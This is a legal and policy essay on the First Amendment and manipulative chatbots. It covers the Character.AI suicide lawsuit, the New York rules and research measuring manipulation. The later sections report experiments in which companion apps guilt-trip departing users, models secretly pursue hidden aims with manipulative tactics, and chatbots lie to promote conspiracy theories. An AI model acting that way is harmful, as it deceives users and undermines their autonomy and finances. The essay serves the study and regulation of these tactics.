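Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to FIRE, a free speech group. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

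In May 2025 Conway refused. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company had compared chatbots with other protected media without showing how they were alike. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, say she accepted neither of the company's main arguments. They leave out that she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, which AM 590 The Answer reports in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

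Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a human who means to express something. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, they cited an old case about a talking cat called Blackie, in which the judges joked that his owners had no need to assert his rights because he could speak for himself. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, since the defendants were companies with First Amendment rights of their own. But Goldman also thinks the companies confused the court by relying on listeners' rights without saying who had created the content.

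Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge then dismissed the case, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026). Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which doesn't bind other courts. The same dispute has come up in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

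### Whether a company is expressing anything

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they apply their own standards to decide what to show. It did not decide whether this is also true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave the decisions to an AI tool.

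Judge Edward Davila took up the open question in August 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. A California law bars platforms from giving children feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google asked Davila to block it, arguing that their feeds tell users "we think you will find this interesting". He refused, reasoning that the algorithms predict what will interest each user from past behaviour, without anyone at the companies deciding what is interesting. He considered removing hate speech different, because employees have written down a judgement about it. He also rejected an argument based on the right to receive information, since children can still search for whatever they want.

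The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the judge protected decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it.

Chatbots fit this reasoning only partly, because they write sentences instead of ranking other people's posts. If the founder instructs the spiritual guide to teach a doctrine, a human has chosen the message. But if the company only rewards the software for whatever increases gifts, and the software ends up praising the man and criticising his sister, nobody has chosen those words. The company's position then looks much more like Meta's. A state would therefore have more freedom to regulate the tuning than the doctrine, which suits a neutral law.

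Davila accepted, though, that information about an audience can make an expressive message more compelling. Awkwardly, a committed sect that tunes its chatbot to win converts could therefore claim more protection than a company that uses the same tactics but believes nothing. To tell them apart, a court would have to ask whether the company had a message of its own, which is close to asking whether it was sincere.

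### What the talk therapy ruling means for chatbot lists

Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban. An appeals court treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct and upheld it. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court disagreed 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* and sent the case back for strict scrutiny.

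Howe (2026) explains the justices' reasoning in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado was regulating "speech as speech" and stopping Chiles from expressing views the state disfavoured to clients who had consented to hear them. Justice Elena Kagan added that a ban on therapy affirming a young person's identity would be just as suspect, but she thought a law that restricted speech on a subject without favouring a side would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, considered Colorado's ban an ordinary standard of medical care that restricted speech incidentally. CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* quotes her warning that therapy consisting only of speech may become "effectively unregulatable".

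If chatbot output is speech, legislators can't avoid *Chiles* by calling a conversation a "technique" or a "design feature" when the law forbids saying certain things. Several items on New York's list look one-sided. For example, a chatbot may urge a girl to confide in her mother but may not urge her to keep a secret from her mother. The state could answer that an instruction to one child isn't an opinion on a public question, and that it has a compelling reason to protect her. That answer seems strong for the ban on encouraging secrecy, and stronger for the ban on encouraging suicide.

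The case for New York's law is weaker for the clause on sentience. A chatbot may tell a child that it can't feel, but not that it can, so New York has chosen a side in an open dispute. The ban on flattery has a similar weakness. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering disparaging trademarks. That rule had allowed complimentary names but refused insulting ones. New York likewise allows a chatbot to criticise a child's poem harshly but not to overpraise it.

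The rule against claiming authority is easier to defend. It is probably content-based, because it depends on what the chatbot says about itself, but it treats a guru and an atheist lecturer alike. It is therefore among the cases Kagan left open. The twelve-hour limit on memory favours no opinion either, but a company could still challenge it by citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to limits on using doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

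### Lies, sales talk and children

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) limits a state's power to restrict speech just because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law against such lies. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Four justices wrote that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false, but that the government may punish lies told to obtain money, as fraud law does.

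Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Kagan, agreed with the result but would have applied a more lenient test to laws against lies about easily checked facts. He thought laws against false statements about philosophy, religion or history were more dangerous, because officials could use them to suppress valuable ideas. His distinction supports a law that covers claims about the shelter money but not claims about the higher being.

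The four justices also thought that other people could correct Alvarez's lie, for instance with a public database of medal winners. That remedy works poorly when a chatbot talks to someone in private, because nobody who could correct it sees the conversation. This is a good reason to require disclosures from the company, but it doesn't justify letting the state decide which doctrines are false.

Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, and misleading advertisements get none. A subscription offer is commercial speech, but a sermon, like a novel, doesn't become an advertisement just because a company profits from it. Requests for charitable gifts get fuller protection than commercial speech, so states need proof of fraud, or a narrow rule, to act on them.

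In 2011 the Supreme Court said the state's power to protect children does not include a "free-floating power to restrict the ideas" they meet. A federal judge quoted that phrase when blocking a Louisiana law on social media accounts, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Louisiana Social Media Parental Consent Law*. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, applying intermediate scrutiny.

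Lower courts have since ruled differently on social media restrictions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026), a judge held that Virginia's one-hour daily limit was content-based because the law exempted news, sports and some other sites. But in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors. Techdirt's Mike Masnick attributes that ruling to moral panic.

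An Arkansas case is perhaps the best warning for anyone drafting a general ban on manipulation. The state barred platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they knew could cause certain harms. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a judge blocked the law because it covered too much protected speech. But Judge Davila's court has twice declined to block California's narrower rule on the use of personal data.

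New York's law also affects adults, because a company must check their age before offering them a chatbot with the features the law forbids for children. The Supreme Court accepted such checks for sexual material that states may keep from children. There is no comparable tradition of letting states keep praise from children, so New York would need convincing evidence that these features do harm.

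### The dispute over machine speech

In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that the alternative is for the government to determine what AI may say. He developed the argument on a panel in September 2026 (transcribed in NetCaucus, 2026), where he said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He also thought that a developer makes an expressive choice when it decides how agreeable its chatbot should be.

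The Aristotle example shows that speech can be protected without a living speaker. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1965, when it protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The user in the political version of the invented case could therefore claim a right to hear the movement's doctrine, whoever or whatever wrote it. It is less clear why that right should cover secret tuning to increase his gifts. Aristotle's text does not change when a reader inherits money. A ban on the tuning would still let the user ask for the doctrine and get it.

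Stanger and Schneier take the opposite view, arguing that the First Amendment protects expressive choice and presumes a speaker who can be persuaded, shamed or jailed. If no person chose the words, they regard the output as a product and think its maker should be responsible for it unless a human adopts it as their own. They also accuse companies of inconsistency. For example, xAI told a court that Grok's outputs are protected speech, but after Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update independent of the model. In *Machine Manipulation*, Peters similarly argues that a social media platform that delegates editing to AI gives up the human control that editorial rights protect, and then uses the AI to manipulate its users.

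This position explains why a company shouldn't escape liability for a chatbot that nobody supervised, but it goes too far as a complete theory of speech. If machine output had no protection, a government could order every chatbot to praise its economic policy, or forbid all of them to discuss a particular religion. Users would lose information even though no human wrote the output. Megan Iorio of EPIC, a privacy group, took a middle position on the panel. She said that government control over the viewpoints people see is probably the greatest danger, but that many of the choices developers make aren't expressive.

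Another argument for regulation is based on the listener's autonomy. In *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, Cheong uses the legal scholar Helen Norton's definition of manipulation as covertly influencing listeners' decisions to the speaker's advantage without their conscious awareness. If free speech matters because it helps people make up their own minds, a rule against such influence serves the same purpose. Cheong also cites an experiment in which a writing assistant trained to favour certain opinions changed what users wrote and what they thought afterwards.

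Autonomy also counts against regulation, because adults can choose a flattering guide, and *Chiles* gave weight to the client's consent. Norton's definition handles this fairly well. The man agreed to nightly talks, but he couldn't agree to a method he didn't know about. Because her definition requires secrecy, it would leave the open advice about his sister to other laws. But if officials dropped that requirement and asked only whether he was thinking autonomously, their answer would probably depend on what they thought of his new beliefs.

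### A religious chatbot under a general law

The founder, the church and the users can exercise a religion, even though a chatbot can't. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't excuse believers from a neutral law that applies to everyone, in that case a ban on the drug peyote. Three years later, it struck down a Florida city's rules against animal sacrifice because the city had written them to stop one religion while allowing most other killing of animals. A ban on hidden tuning to increase payments would be neutral in this sense, but a ban on "spiritual manipulation" would not, because it would single out religion.

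Exemptions can undo a law's neutrality toward religion. If a law spares comparable secular activities, or lets officials grant exceptions case by case, the state needs a compelling reason to refuse a religious group an exemption. A church whose youth chatbot breaks New York's rules could point to the exemption for narrow research and technical tools. The state would reply that a tool limited to spreadsheets doesn't imitate a friend, which seems like a real difference.

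Parents who want a chatbot to teach the catechism might also cite *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Supreme Court sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from school lessons that conflicted with their faith. But that case concerned lessons that a public school imposed, whereas New York imposes none and leaves parents free to teach the catechism themselves.

The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 protects religious practice more strongly than *Smith* does. When the federal government substantially burdens someone's religious practice, even through a general law, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Many states have similar laws. An FTC order against a religious chatbot could be subject to this test.

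The sincerity test also applies here, because these defences protect only beliefs that people actually hold. If the company's files showed that its owners only pretended to believe in the higher being, the company would have no religious practice to defend.

Legislators could exempt all religious chatbots, but a company could then use tactics on religious converts that it may not use on a political party's recruits. The exemption would also encourage operators to invent a religion to qualify. It would be largely unnecessary if the rule were narrow enough for sincere believers to comply with, such as a requirement that a company disclose that it rewards its chatbot for increasing donations.

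### Freedom of thought in international law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 18. States may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety or the rights of others, but not thought itself, even in an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1993 that it allows no limits on freedom of thought or on the freedom to adopt a religion. Lawyers call this inner freedom the *forum internum*. Article 18 also forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a belief.

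This absolute protection long seemed to need little enforcement, because nobody could reach directly into another person's mind. Cheong describes how that is changing. Researchers in Texas combined brain scans with a language model and recovered the gist of people's thoughts, though not the exact words.

In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that personalised algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. Two years later Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought has four elements: people should not have to reveal their thoughts, nobody should punish them for their thoughts, nobody should impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. Human rights treaties also require states to protect people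 from abuses by private companies. Together, these ideas support a claim that governments have a duty to stop manipulative chatbots.

The claim is persuasive for extreme methods. If a company used a headset to stimulate a customer's brain until he felt devoted to its founder, few people would want the company's freedom of expression weighed against his freedom of thought. But an absolute right can't be weighed against other rights even in milder cases. Advertisers, missionaries and campaigners all try to change minds, often by methods that their audience only half notices. If "alter" were defined broadly enough to cover these attempts, a state would have to ban most of them.

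The word "impermissibly" is supposed to prevent this, but it leaves officials to decide which influences are permissible. An official who considers a sect absurd may conclude that nobody could have joined it freely. Russian courts reasoned roughly this way when they accused the Jehovah's Witnesses of mind control. It would be safer to limit the absolute right to protection against coercion and methods that give a person no opportunity to think, and to leave milder manipulation to ordinary laws. Under those laws, courts can weigh the interests of the speaker and of listeners who want to hear the message.

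In the United States, the argument that freedom of thought obliges the government to protect people from companies is weak, because the Constitution generally restrains the government, not private companies. When the Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a man could keep obscene films at home, it objected to the state's power over his mind. A legislature may still choose to protect people from companies.

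Collecting evidence to protect thought can also turn into supervising it. Chat logs would help prove what the spiritual guide did, but they would also contain the man's grief, his doubts and perhaps his prayers. If officials could demand the logs whenever they suspected manipulation, they would be reading what he might once have told only a priest. That conflicts with Shaheed's principle that people shouldn't have to reveal their thoughts.

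An authority could instead start with the company's training instructions and internal tests, and read a user's conversations only with the user's consent or when someone's life is in danger. Some cases would fail as a result, because a user who is happy with his new faith will often refuse consent.

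## Measuring manipulation without judging the conclusion

A court that may not ask whether a belief is true can still ask whether a technique changed what people did. Chatbot operators can measure this by randomly giving some of their users a message with the technique and others the same message without it. The technique's effect is the share of people in the first group who take a particular decision, such as making a gift, minus the share in the second group who do.

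### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the company behind the spiritual guide tests whether its chatbot's advice to avoid skeptical relatives affects how much users give. It randomly assigns half of 2,000 new users to the usual chatbot and half to a version that teaches the same doctrine and asks for the same gifts but never comments on relatives. After three months, 120 people with the usual chatbot and 70 with the other version have given more than $1,000. These figures are invented.

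Effect = 120/1,000 − 70/1,000 = 12% − 7% = 5 percentage points

With groups this large, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If each group had only 100 people and the percentages were the same, the interval would run from about −3 to 13 points, and the company could reasonably say that the advice might have had no effect.

A third group of 1,000 could use a chatbot that asks for gifts without teaching any doctrine. If 20 of them (2%) gave, the doctrine would account for 5 percentage points (7 minus 2) and the advice about relatives for another 5. An authority could act on the effect of the advice without acting on the effect of the doctrine.

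This arithmetic doesn't require anyone to decide whether the higher being exists. If the company replaced the higher being with the political movement and again counted 120 and 70 donors, the effect would still be 5 points. If the effect were larger for one doctrine, that would only show that the technique works better on some audiences. The result could help an EU authority prove that a technique changed decisions, which is one part of material distortion.

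### From a group to one person

About 70 of the 120 donors in the first group would probably have given anyway. If the advice discouraged nobody from giving, it caused the other 50, or 42 percent, to give. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, and on these figures alone, any one donor would more likely than not have given without the advice. The average effect could by itself show that the technique probably caused an individual's donation only if it more than doubled the number of donors, for example from 70 to 150.

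A regulator seeking a fine doesn't need to identify the 50 people. But if the bereaved man had to prove that the advice caused his loss, he would need evidence about himself, such as logs showing that his gifts jumped after the chatbot criticised his sister. Even then, nobody can observe what he would have done in those three months without the advice.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as the same message. The example assumed a doctrine with no teaching about relatives. If the doctrine holds that unbelieving relatives endanger the soul, a chatbot that never mentions them is teaching a different doctrine, and the 5 points include the effect of that belief. An official who called the warning about relatives a mere technique would be telling believers what their religion teaches. It would be safer to test features that a company could drop without changing the teaching, such as nightly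 praise or requests for money at three in the morning.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer a fairly clean test because a user's goodbye marks the decision that a manipulative reply tries to change. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps, each after only four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making users feel guilty for leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

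The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics taken from the apps. People stayed 16 seconds on average after the neutral farewell. After a curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The other four tactics also kept people longer, but by less. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra activity, but enjoyment did not. In a further experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

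Researchers could make this comparison without knowing whether anything the chatbot said was true. But it doesn't fully separate technique from message because, unlike a farewell, a promise of one more thing invites an answer. A fairer comparison would replace the farewell with a message that gives the extra information immediately. The decision studied was also trivial, because researchers can't ethically make people lose their savings to test a tactic.

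A regulator that relied on people to object would miss the most effective tactic, the curiosity hook, and mostly find less effective ones. In a separate study, 1,137 people rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it didn't make them significantly more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. Acting needy and pretending to physically restrain the user did, although both kept users for less time than the hook in the earlier experiment.

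### Manipulative tactics and a hidden aim

Google DeepMind's researchers tried to separate manipulative tactics from the aim they serve. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two groups discussed it with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which was secretly instructed to favour one side. For one group, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other, it was given only the aim and told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards.

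The published counts give these shares:

| Decision or preference | Cards | Chat with hidden aim only | Chat with hidden aim and tactics | Difference between the chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a campaign on the policy | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 0.1 points |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | 2.4 points |
| Strengthened their preference for a fund | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 7.4 points |
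| Switched to the other supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% | 14.4 points |

The last column is close to the measure in the invented example. Chance could easily explain the two differences in what people did with money, but not the two differences in stated preference. The tactics seem to have changed some opinions with little effect on what people paid for, though the sums were only a few dollars.

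The experiment probably understates what the tactics can do, because the model given only an aim used some of them anyway. In the policy conversations, 8.8 percent of its replies contained at least one tactic, compared with 30.3 percent when it had instructions to use them. The large gap for supplements may instead overstate the tactics' effect, because the model given only an aim was a weak point of comparison. It did worse than the cards, perhaps because its safety training on health made it dull and repetitive.

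Akbulut and colleagues found that users' beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the user's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a user was already resisting. Still, whether a chatbot breaks the law could depend on whether the law counts forbidden tactics or requires an effect.

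Outcomes in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a court shouldn't assume that a result from one country holds in another. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones. When another model played the human, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent. A company's simulation of the bereaved man's three months would therefore be weak evidence of what happened to him.

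### What people do once they know

If a hidden aim matters to people, revealing it should change how they respond. Smith and colleagues tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot secretly steered everyone towards a harmful conclusion. During the conversation, about half the participants saw notices that identified its tactics and possible hidden incentives. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who didn't see the notices moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion, while those who did moved 3.3 points.

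The 12-point difference doesn't depend on whether the conclusions were right, although the researchers chose harmful ones. But the warnings told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which might also put them off good advice. No group in the study saw the same warnings about an honest chatbot. A cleaner test would show users of both honest and manipulative chatbots a notice that states only a fact about the company, such as "the operator rewards this chatbot for increasing gifts".

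The researchers also revealed the hidden aim afterwards and asked everyone to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of five questions they fell further among people who hadn't seen the notices. A court could use a similar measure of regret. In the invented experiment, the company could tell all 190 donors how it had designed their chatbot and offer to return their money. If 40 of the 120 donors in the first group accepted, but only 5 of the 70 in the second, the technique would look much worse than it does from the 5-point effect alone.

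Both groups are necessary because some donors regret any large gift. The company should also reveal only the technique, because arguing that the higher being is imaginary would change what is being measured. The measure would still miss devoted users who stand by their gifts, and people who later lose their faith might regret even gifts that no technique influenced.

### Fact-checking persuasive chatbots

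Some measures need an answer key, a list of correct answers for marking what the chatbot said. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion, used one measure that needs a key and one that doesn't. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. The measure that needs no key compared people whose chatbot tried to persuade them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and it works for any opinion, left or right.

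The researchers also instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the best result of the eight. Some strategies based on psychology, such as reframing an issue to suit the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average. Training mattered more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

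A legislature therefore can't define manipulation by the size of its effect, since by that test the most manipulative of the eight strategies would be the one that offered evidence. The same caution applies to the 2026 paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, because the better persuader may have better arguments. A legislature has to identify an improper technique on other grounds, such as concealment or pressure. Measurement can then show whether the technique had any effect.

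Measuring accuracy requires judging which claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely. It rated 81 percent of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

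The errors may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A court should therefore be slow to infer that a false claim in a transcript changed the user's mind.

Like any test of truth, fact-checking works only on claims that can be checked, so it suits the claim about the shelter money but not the claims about the higher being or the course of history. Comparing accuracy rates could also favour doctrines that make few claims about the observable world, because fact-checkers would have little or nothing to check.

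### Arguing people into conspiracy theories and out of them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. People rated their belief in a theory, discussed it with GPT-4 and rated it again. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that belief fell by about 20 percent, and *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that the reduction lasted more than two months. Most readers would welcome that result, which makes it a good test of whether a rule is neutral. If the same method can also talk people into conspiracy theories, a rule about methods must treat both uses alike.

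*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether a chatbot could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. The 3,996 American participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly told the chatbot to argue for or against it, and at first allowed it to lie in either case. In the first experiment, with a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard version, the rise was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9.

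These averages show, without any answer key, that the method can serve opposite conclusions. But the standard model behaved somewhat differently under the same instructions. Fact-checking found that 22.8 percent of its claims were false when it promoted a theory, but only 4.5 percent when it argued against one. A regulator would need an answer key to say that one chatbot had lied more. Fact-checkers can provide one for claims about the moon landing, but this is harder while events are still developing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) addresses that situation.

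In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing against conspiracy theories stayed at 11 points, but its effect when promoting them fell to 4.6, partly because the model sometimes argued against theories it had been told to promote. Such an instruction is probably a good safeguard for checkable claims. But if a court ordered a spiritual chatbot to say only accurate things, the model would have to determine which statements about God are accurate.

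Newer models varied a great deal when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Few people would object to a model refusing to promote the chemtrails theory. But if a model promoted one religion and refused to promote another, the same measurement would reveal the bias.

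Checking claims for accuracy would miss some manipulation, even with a complete answer key. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the first two versions of GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model selected facts that seemed to support the theories and left out context. An authority could again check whether the chatbot changes its account to suit each user, but that would miss a chatbot that misleads everyone in the same way.

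### How reliably people and models label tactics

To apply a rule about techniques, someone has to recognise them. Researchers measure agreement between raters on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the study of goodbyes, two of the researchers coded the replies and agreed almost perfectly, scoring between 0.91 and 1 for each app. They had only six categories, which they had developed from those replies, and every reply came at the same moment in a conversation.

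Agreement was much lower for whole conversations and broader lists of tactics. Smith and colleagues used 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, which is close to chance. The team gave up on automatic labelling and instead had the manipulative chatbot record which tactic it was about to use.

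Google DeepMind's automatic judge matched experts on 95 percent of clear examples, but it matched ordinary raters on only 57 percent of a set with many borderline cases. On a small sample of those cases, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, and their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below zero. In court, jurors would be ordinary people like those raters, and a company's lawyers would bring up the borderline cases.

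These numbers are a reason to prefer narrow categories. "Asks the user to stay after the user has said goodbye" and "encourages secrecy", which New York bans, should both give more consistent results than "flatters the user". Company records can sometimes replace labelling, as the chatbot's own record did for Smith and colleagues. If the records show that a company instructed its chatbot to make departing users feel guilty, a court needn't ask experts whether the messages appeal to guilt. Records won't help when a system has learned a tactic that nobody wrote down.

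### Whether the raters' own beliefs affect the labels

Some definitions of manipulative tactics depend on judgments about what is true. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, and a false promise as offering a reward that is highly unlikely to materialise. Under those definitions, an atheist could label every mention of hell an appeal to fear and every mention of heaven a false promise, while a believer could label none of them as either. They also count raising doubts about information from institutions such as the news media as a tactic. A rater who trusts the media will probably find this tactic more often in the speech of people who don't.

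Their definition of an appeal to guilt depends less on truth, because the message only has to make people feel that they have done wrong. But it also covers an ordinary call to repentance. A law could cover only appeals with a further feature that raters can observe, such as the use of guilt to stop a person from leaving or to obtain a payment.

The conspiracy experiments give some reason to suspect that people judge a persuader partly by its conclusion. In the first experiment, participants discussed a conspiracy theory they had chosen and found partly credible. They rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger, even though more of its claims were false. But participants were rating their own conversations, and people labelling tactics in other people's conversations might judge differently. The ratings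 may also reflect other differences in what the two chatbots said.

Researchers could directly test whether doctrine affects raters' judgments by changing only the doctrine in a set of transcripts, so that the same praise, secrecy and requests for money come from an established church, a new sect, a socialist party or a nationalist one. They would then randomly assign the versions to raters. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that raters find manipulation in 60 of 100 transcripts in the sect version and 35 of the same 100 in the church version. The 25-point gap would measure the effect of the doctrine on the raters, just as the earlier 5 points measured the effect of the advice on donors.

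Courts could ask expert witnesses to pass such a test before they testify, which the rival experts in the brainwashing cases never had to do. Courts could also hide the doctrine from raters by replacing names and articles of faith with neutral words, though this would be hard to do with a transcript about a messiah. If a label keeps changing when only the doctrine changes, a court would do better to drop it and rely on what can be observed directly in the transcript, such as how many times the chatbot asked for money after the man had said no.
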